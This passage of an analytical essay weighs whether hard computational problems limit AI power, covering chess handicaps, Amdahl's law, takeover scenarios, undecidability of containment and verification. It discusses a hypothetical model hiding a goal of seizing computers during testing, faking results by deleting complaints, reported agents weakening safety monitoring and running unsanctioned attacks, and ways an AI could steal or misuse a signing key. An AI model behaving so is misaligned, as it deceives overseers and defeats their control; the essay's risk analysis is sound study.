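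The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI's main strength is processing information quickly, but it also shows that this strength is enough to beat experts at a task Barak and Edelman doubted AI would do well. Coaching with AI didn't close the gap, although the debaters had no AI advising them during the conversations, whereas the chief executive in Barak and Edelman's argument would.

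## How much power does a modest advantage in problem solving bring?

Even if hard problems keep AI systems just slightly ahead of people, AI will change little only if a slight advantage in solving problems brings only slightly more influence. But AI out-persuaded elite debaters merely by writing faster and at greater length, and the objection depends on such cases being rare.

### From a better move to a won match

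Contests are the clearest exception, because the winner often takes everything however narrow the margin. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, which is 476 points higher. By the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94.

Suppose they play five games and whoever wins at least three takes the match. If Carlsen wins each game with probability 0.06, the chance that Carlsen wins three, four or five of them is

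10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002.

Komodo therefore wins about 99.8 per cent of matches.

This calculation treats the expected score as a probability of winning, although a draw counts as half a win. A score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88 per cent of games and draws the rest. It would then fail to win a match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, and it compares ratings from separate pools, since programs earn theirs mostly against other programs. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) points out that an engine's strength also depends on its hardware and search depth. The 94 per cent is a rough figure, but nobody doubts that Komodo would win.

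A more serious problem is that 476 points is a large edge. A player with a small edge, who wins 55 per cent of games, wins only 59 per cent of five-game matches and about 84 per cent of 101-game matches. The example supports Gwern's argument mainly because the gap builds up within each game, over dozens of moves that may each be only slightly better than the opponent's. A war or an election may offer too few chances for a slight advantage to build up in this way.

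### Playing without a queen

Both sides in chess start with equal forces, but Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that an AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. With a rating of about 1100, titotal had roughly a one in a million chance of beating Stockfish 14 in a normal game, but did much better after removing some of Stockfish's pieces.

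| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|--|--|
| Queen | Lost only one game in ten |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Won about 2 per cent |
| Knight | Lost every game |

However, Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position. The team behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions of it to play with missing pieces against networks that imitate human players. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the best programs could not reliably beat players rated above 2000 at such odds. The new versions can challenge the world's best players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura drew a match of very fast games against Leela without its queen, then lost 14–2 when it lacked a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it lacked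 a rook.

More calculation helps these versions only up to a point. When playing without a queen, if they examine more than about 800 positions per move, they begin to play like ordinary strong programs, which are worse at playing with this handicap. Overcoming a shortage of resources therefore depends partly on knowing what mistakes the opponent tends to make. Leela learned this through a great deal of practice, and an AI planning to seize power would find such practice harder to get.

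The online results also overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing tend to keep playing. At a tournament described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela played five games without its knights, winning one, drawing three and losing one.

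Extra resources are worth more to people who can use them well. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Understanding AI points out that anyone can play as well as a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. People could similarly ask rival AI systems for advice, if those systems are nearly as capable and give honest answers.

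### Small gains over many steps

Outside contests, small advantages can add up over a long task. Suppose a worker gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is pᴴ, so the longest task that the worker completes half the time has

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide rapid progress.

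| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|--|--|
| 90 per cent | About 7 |
| 99 per cent | 69 |
| 99.9 per cent | 693 |
| 99.99 per cent | 6,931 |

Raising a worker's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it complete tasks ten times as long, although its score on a test of single steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that nobody corrects mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also gave language models the simple job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The largest Qwen3 model they tested almost always got the first step right, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 steps. Models that answered without reasoning first became less accurate after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models avoided this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in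 one go. A worker who can find and repair mistakes gains less from a small rise in accuracy, because one mistake no longer ruins the task.

Gains can also multiply across the factors that determine someone's output. If a scientist's output is the product of seven factors, such as motivation and creativity, someone 10 per cent better on each produces nearly twice as much. Gains that compound over time can take much longer to add up. If two investors start with equal wealth and one earns one per cent a year more, that investor takes about 70 years to become twice as rich as the other. If the advantage were one per cent a day, it would take about 70 days.

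### A million ordinary workers

Copying can bring power without any advantage in problem solving. Gwern observes that people have to try out millions of children and train the best for 15 years or more to produce a world champion at Go, while DeepMind can copy AlphaZero to another computer. A million copies of a competent office worker, running day and night, would work as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks.

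AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that the total amount of mental work is what matters. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So being somewhat cleverer than any person should not enable an AI to invent better weapons than a whole society can. But AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

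Copies need hardware, and copies of one model share its blind spots, so adding more copies won't catch an error that they all make. Copies also don't automatically gain power for themselves. AI Impacts expects people to own such systems at first and to keep the income the systems earn.

### Neurons and culture

Gwern also argues from animals that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous consequences.

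| Animal | Neurons |
|--|--|
| Fly | 250,000 |
| Frog | 16 million |
| Mouse | 71 million |
| Cat | 760 million |
| Human | 86 billion |
| Elephant | 267 billion |

A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, yet mice often escape. From this comparison, each extra neuron seems to add less than the one before. But people have 113 times as many neurons as cats, and they have driven many species to extinction and travelled to the moon.

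Elephants are a problem for this argument because they have three times as many neurons as people but far less influence. Gwern suggests that many of those neurons are needed to run their huge bodies. If so, neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence and can't show how fast the returns to intelligence diminish.

It is also unclear whether individual intelligence made humans dominant. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) sets out the standard view that people dominate because they can solve almost any kind of problem, and so can adapt any habitat to their needs. AI Impacts gives more weight to shared knowledge. It compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. People had brains of about the modern size for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, which supports the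 shared-knowledge explanation.

Culture can preserve knowledge that a clever individual would discard. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and becomes edible after long soaking and toasting. A cook who skipped a tedious step would notice nothing wrong, because amounts of cyanide too small to taste cause serious harm over time. The practice therefore survives only if people copy it faithfully.

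The two explanations overlap because people need intelligence to build on what others know. In *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, Miu and Morgan (2020) simulated populations that learned in different ways. On hard tasks, the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined existing ideas.

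If culture made people powerful, a single AI with a slightly better mind would gain less than the animal comparison suggests. But AI systems start with much of human culture because they train on what people have written. They could also share new knowledge more easily than people do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) explains that people rely on teaching and language because they can't transfer thoughts directly, whereas machines can send each other data or even the state of a computation. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. AI systems may still lack knowledge that people acquire only by working together, and people can deny them the jobs, property and legal rights that make knowledge useful.

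### The slowest step

An AI that thinks better or runs more copies of itself will not necessarily finish an experiment sooner. Understanding AI argues that living things, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict fully, so even a superintelligence would have to try things out and wait for the results.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the effect of such delays. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

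S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply similar reasoning to an imaginary 36-month project. It consists of 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory, including three months of biological processes that nobody can hurry. If AI made the mental work 100 times faster and the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take

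24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

That is ten times faster than before. Even if everything except the biology became instantaneous, the project would still take three months, so the speed-up could not exceed 12-fold. If AI sped up only the mental work, the limit would be threefold. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about these assumptions, and seven thought the 25-fold figure for running experiments was too high.

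Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents working with people, notes that extra agents can take on more routine work in the same time. With enough laboratories, an AI could run a thousand three-month experiments side by side. But a discovery that requires ten such experiments, each depending on the result of the last, will take two and a half years however many laboratories there are.

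### A ceiling on the advantage

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that knowledge has to grow in sequence. Archimedes was as brilliant as later scientists, but he could not have discovered relativity without algebraic notation, planetary observations and modern experiments on light.

In Luuk's model, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time, and can test some of them only after confirming others. Most scenarios include many worthless hypotheses. A test takes equally long whoever runs it. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

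β + (1 − β)r.

The "intelligence multiplier" is this chance for the more intelligent agent divided by the same chance for the other. If half the hypotheses are useful (r = 0.5), an agent with β = 0.9 is only 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. As r approaches zero, the multiplier approaches nine (0.9/0.1), and it can't go higher however difficult the task is.

Luuk then simulated six scenarios with 100 potentially useful hypotheses, running each 100 times at five levels of intelligence. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses are "chokepoints" that require authorisation, which makes a digital test 20 times longer and a physical test five times longer. The table shows the average time each agent took to make every discovery open to it.

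| Scenario | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Multiplier |
|--|--|--|--|
| Most knowledge available, no added worthless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many worthless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little initial knowledge | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

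Luuk argues that anyone who predicts a sudden takeover faces a dilemma. Intelligence helps greatly only when useful hypotheses are rare, but in the physical world finding them requires slow tests. Luuk accepts that an AI could escape this limit in purely digital domains, where tests are quick.

The simulation is less reassuring about competition. Slow tests delay both agents, so they don't reduce the multiplier. If each physical test takes a week, the more intelligent agent finishes in about ten weeks and the other in about 88. Ten weeks gives people more time to react than a few hours would, but the slower agent still finishes a year and a half later. Luuk emphasises that digital chokepoints slow the more intelligent agent 4.9-fold and the ordinary one only 1.6-fold, but in absolute terms they delay the more intelligent agent less, by 41 units of time compared with 56.

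The ceiling is nine because β is set to 0.1 for the weaker agent and 0.9 for the stronger one. If the weaker agent's β is 0.0009 instead, the ceiling is 1,000 and the simulated advantage reaches 82. Luuk doesn't estimate β for real scientists, so the model can't show that a superintelligence would have only a modest lead over them.

Luuk presents the simulation as a stress test of the argument, not as a model of real AI systems. It leaves out competitive races, discovery by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results, and an agent in it can't learn about one hypothesis by testing another. Luuk calls the fixed duration of tests the strongest assumption, and grants that a better instrument could make all later tests much faster.

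An AI might also make some tests unnecessary, as AlphaFold 2 did for many protein structures, but AlphaFold 2 first had to be trained on decades of laboratory measurements.

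## Which conclusions about AI risk survive strong limits on intelligence?

Suppose the objectors are right by a wide margin. Then every method for solving the hard problems that matter takes exponentially many steps, so a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger instances. An AI's ability rises only with the logarithm of its effective compute. Self-improvement may speed up for a while, but there is no singularity, and ability eventually levels off.

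The table separates AI risk into five claims, because people often discuss it as a single claim that these premises would refute. It lists a verdict on each claim, first with the premises granted and then with them denied. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Claim | If the limits hold | If they don't |
|--|--|--|
| An AI that can predict everyone suddenly takes over | False | Still unproven |
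| AI research speeds up several times over | Possible, but a tenfold speed-up is much harder | Possible, perhaps far beyond tenfold |
| People use AI to do serious harm | Survives | Survives, with stronger tools on both sides |
| Misaligned agents of roughly human ability do serious harm | Survives | Survives, and abler agents would be harder to stop |
| People gradually lose influence over their institutions | Survives | Survives, and may happen sooner |

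### A mind that predicts everyone

Strong limits on intelligence rule out the most dramatic scenario, in which an AI becomes vastly more intelligent within days, predicts how everyone will respond, and carries out a plan that nobody can stop. If each step in a conflict can go ten ways, and the AI can't safely ignore any of them, a millionfold increase in computing power lets it look only six steps further ahead.

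Even if the premises are false, the scenario doesn't follow. Aaronson's (2017) survey *P ?= NP* explains that if P equals NP and someone finds a practical method for every problem in NP, that method would break almost all the cryptography on the internet and find a formal proof of any conjecture that has a reasonably short one. Aaronson thought that it might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one, because it would automate only the kinds of creativity whose results, such as proofs, a computer can quickly check. A computer can't quickly check, for example, whether a plan to overthrow a government would succeed.

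*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a contest that was unequal enough, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. These limits don't rule out a takeover by an AI that predicts people imperfectly and seizes opportunities as they arise, which is how some generals and politicians have taken power.

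### Faster research without a singularity

If A(t) is the level that AI would reach by time t with only human researchers, automation that made research ten times faster would give A(10t). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even though the curve would keep its basic shape. The argument holds however ability is measured, because systems that would have taken people ten years to build would arrive in one.

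A company six months ahead of its rival would then have a lead equivalent to five years of human research. During a three-month safety test, AI would advance by the equivalent of two and a half years of human research. The paper warns that society would lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived, and that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. AI could speed up safety research too, but deliberation in companies and parliaments is harder to speed up.

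However, the logarithmic premise makes a tenfold speed-up much harder than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so making ten years of progress in one year would require a ten-billion-fold increase. Chip factories could supply only a tiny part of that in a year, so better algorithms would have to supply the rest, and nobody knows whether so much improvement is possible. Even a threefold speed-up would require a thousandfold increase each year. Amdahl's law also implies that research can become ten times faster only if AI speeds up more than nine-tenths of the work, including the time spent waiting for experiments.

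Someone who accepts the premises therefore has good reason to expect a smaller speed-up, but even that could cause trouble. If research only doubled in speed, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after what would have been four years of progress at the earlier pace.

### People with capable tools

A limit on how capable AI can become doesn't limit how cheaply people can obtain the abilities it already has. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will take over, but they expect people to use it for warfare, manipulation and other illicit purposes, and they consider these risks real.

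Hacking provides the clearest recent evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

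Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

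Computational hardness offers little protection against this kind of misuse, because an attacker still needs only one flaw. Even if AI never became more capable, attacks would grow more common as the price fell and more people obtained models without safeguards. If the premises are false, attackers may also discover methods no human expert knows, though defenders could use the same models to look for them first.

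### Agents with goals that nobody intended

Aaronson wrote in his survey that robots could defeat us with better heuristics than ours, without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly. Gwern quotes this remark, which is one of several warnings in the survey against reading too much into the P versus NP problem. Aaronson argued only that P ≠ NP doesn't prevent machines from acquiring such heuristics, not that they will.

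An agent can do serious harm without being superintelligent. A dishonest accountant with access to a firm's money can ruin the firm without being the cleverest person there, if colleagues aren't paying attention. An AI agent with access to a company's computers is in a similar position, except that every copy of the same model is likely to share its faults.

Barak and Edelman think that loss of control requires more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. In their view, AI systems with such goals would also have to be far more useful in several important fields than systems with only short-term goals, because otherwise people could use the short-term systems to defend themselves. They doubt that this condition will hold, because they expect superior intelligence to add little to long-range strategy.

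But a system could have a long-term goal without being good at long-range strategy. Suppose that training produces an excellent programmer that also aims to gain control of more computers. Developers keep models that score well and retrain those that don't, so the system can best serve its hidden goal by doing good work. During testing, it behaves exactly like a model that aims only at good scores. Its whole strategy may be to do its job until it has a chance to take control of more computers. The company chose it for its programming, and people who avoid AI with long-term goals may use it without knowing that it has one.

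Ordinary commercial pressure could have the same effect. A company that judges its AI programmer by results also rewards it for faking them, for instance by deleting customers' complaints. If the company finds out months later and trains the model not to do this, the model may become honest, or it may learn to avoid only cheating that someone would eventually discover, which requires it to think further ahead than before.

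Barak and Edelman anticipated part of this reply. They imagine an AI that writes code and also writes the tests for its own future work. It might write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. They argue that training gives the system no reason to do this, because it rewards each task separately. This is a good answer when the hidden goal would lower the system's scores during training. It is less convincing when the goal would make a difference only after training, because then training does nothing to remove it.

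A defender of their view can also say that AI systems with hidden goals would have to be very common to defeat us, since otherwise honest systems could watch them. Nobody knows how often training produces hidden goals. Monitoring by honest systems would help a lot, but only if people could tell which systems were honest. Companies have a strong incentive to find out, as they do with dishonest employees.

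AI agents that are not superintelligent already exceed their instructions. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the victim will later install. The institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of the institute's routine tests. OpenAI has published accounts of a series of incidents involving its agents, including two in which they weakened the company's safety monitoring. These cases aren't good evidence of hidden long-term goals, because an agent that pursues an ordinary task too persistently could behave the same way.

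### Losing influence without a contest

People could also hand over control voluntarily, one decision at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a process in which institutions transfer important decisions to AI, and people lose both the ability to influence the outcome and any realistic way to reverse the change. People who delegate decisions to an AI keep their influence if they can still overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement.

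This process doesn't require AI to be more intelligent than people, only cheaper or faster, so it could happen even under strong limits on intelligence. Suppose that an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company and that a person needs an hour to review each one. The company would need 125 people working eight-hour days to check them all. A competitor that skips the reviews saves 125 salaries, and may do better even if its AI makes slightly worse decisions than a person would.

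Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do and C_control for people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The objectors' premises restrict only the first quantity. If AI improves slowly but oversight improves more slowly still, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither quantity has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate.

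They also insist that extinction needs a separate argument. People live in many places under very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Strong limits on intelligence are reassuring about extinction, because an AI of modest ability would find it harder to defeat every attempt at recovery. Such limits are much less reassuring about a permanent loss of human influence, which could happen while everyone remained alive and prosperous.

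### Hard problems for the defenders

The same hardness results limit the people who try to make AI safe. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input of up to n bits will make a program crash within a number of steps polynomial in n. An attacker who finds a bad input can demonstrate it immediately, but a defender has to show that none exists. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, no fast method can do this for every program.

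Defenders would benefit in this respect if the objectors were wrong, because a practical method for NP problems would quickly find a proof that a program was secure whenever a reasonably short one existed. But the method would also break most encryption, which defenders need to keep secrets.

With no bound on the number of steps, the problem is worse than intractable. In 1936 Alan Turing used diagonalization to prove that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence with certainty. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which decides whether any given program will harm people, and derive a contradiction:

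1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T eventually stops.
4. The harm-checker could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

For example, suppose T searches the even numbers greater than two and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To decide whether the new program is harmful, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

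The argument applies to many properties besides harm. By a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written. The number of lines in a program, for example, can simply be counted. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which first assumes that a program that never produces any output lacks the property. If q is a program that has the property, then a new program that runs T on I and then behaves like q has the property exactly when T stops. If the program that never produces output has the property instead, the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

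Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking these theorems don't apply to them. A computer with m bits of memory and no outside input must stop or repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it stops by waiting, but one kilobyte of memory allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ states, so the wait could be impossibly long.

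### What a checker can still do

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies that engineers need to judge only the particular programs they build, not arbitrary ones. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, mathematicians can prove particular theorems without a procedure that settles every statement.

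CSER also argues that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. This may be impractical for an agent whose job is to write and run software. But being able to run any program doesn't make a machine uncontainable in the ordinary sense. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can still disconnect it from the internet.

The theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but it allows one that approves a program only after finding a proof that the program is safe, and refuses everything else. Such a checker never approves a dangerous program, though it will refuse some safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the control strategy also permits all its harmless actions. They accept that approximate solutions could bring the error rate as close to zero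 as desired, but not to zero. Even a low error rate could matter when there are many agents. A monitor that misses one harmful action in 1,000 will miss about ten if agents attempt 10,000.

Alfonseca and colleagues also dismissed formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. They wrote that it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. Its scope has grown since then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

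The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all. A proof can cover them together by reasoning about the code, which is another case of avoiding an exponential search. Whether an arbitrary program can crash remains undecidable in general, but these programs were among the manageable cases.

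The guarantees cover only 239 chosen entry points into the libraries, and they assume that the chip and operating system behave as the mathematical model of them does. They also concern whether a program crashes, which is easy to define, while nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone could write one down. For an AI that acts in the world, the lack of a definition may be a greater obstacle than undecidability. CSER acknowledges that complex programs may have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee in practice.

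In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but show that developers could construct provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. This approach works for properties that are preserved when operations are combined, but harmlessness often isn't. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email can leak the file, even if each action is harmless on its own.

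For now, verification is more useful for the software around an AI than for the AI itself. Barak and Edelman, for example, proposed proving important software secure. They complained that safety researchers concentrated on giving AI the right goals and neglected prevention. Verified systems would also protect against human criminals, so the work would be worthwhile even if no AI ever tried to escape.

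### Safeguards from hard problems

Adams doesn't work out a design for confining AI with hard problems, but one might use existing cryptography. For example, a bank could let an AI prepare payments but carry out only those with a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key stored on a separate device. To forge a signature, the AI would have to solve a problem that seems hard even on typical inputs. The same technique could protect a shutdown order or restrict certain chips to running approved models.

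This is a sensible use of hardness, because the designer chooses the problem and can easily make it harder. It also doesn't require anyone to define harm or understand how the AI works. But it protects only the actions that require the key. The AI might steal the key through a flaw in the device's software, or persuade the key's owner to sign a misleading payment, and AI systems are already more persuasive than elite debaters. The problem may also turn out to be easier than it seems, as happened with some of the internet's cryptography in December 2026.

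The events of 2026 don't support Adams's other claim, that natural hard problems already confine AI. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* observed that AI was providing most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remained unbreakable. If so, the difficulty of breaking those codes protected encrypted secrets but didn't stop AI from becoming more capable elsewhere.

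A signing device at least exposes little to attack. Its software can be short enough for someone to prove that it never reveals the key, and the device can display exactly what it is about to sign. The person holding it still has to understand the payment and be willing to refuse it.
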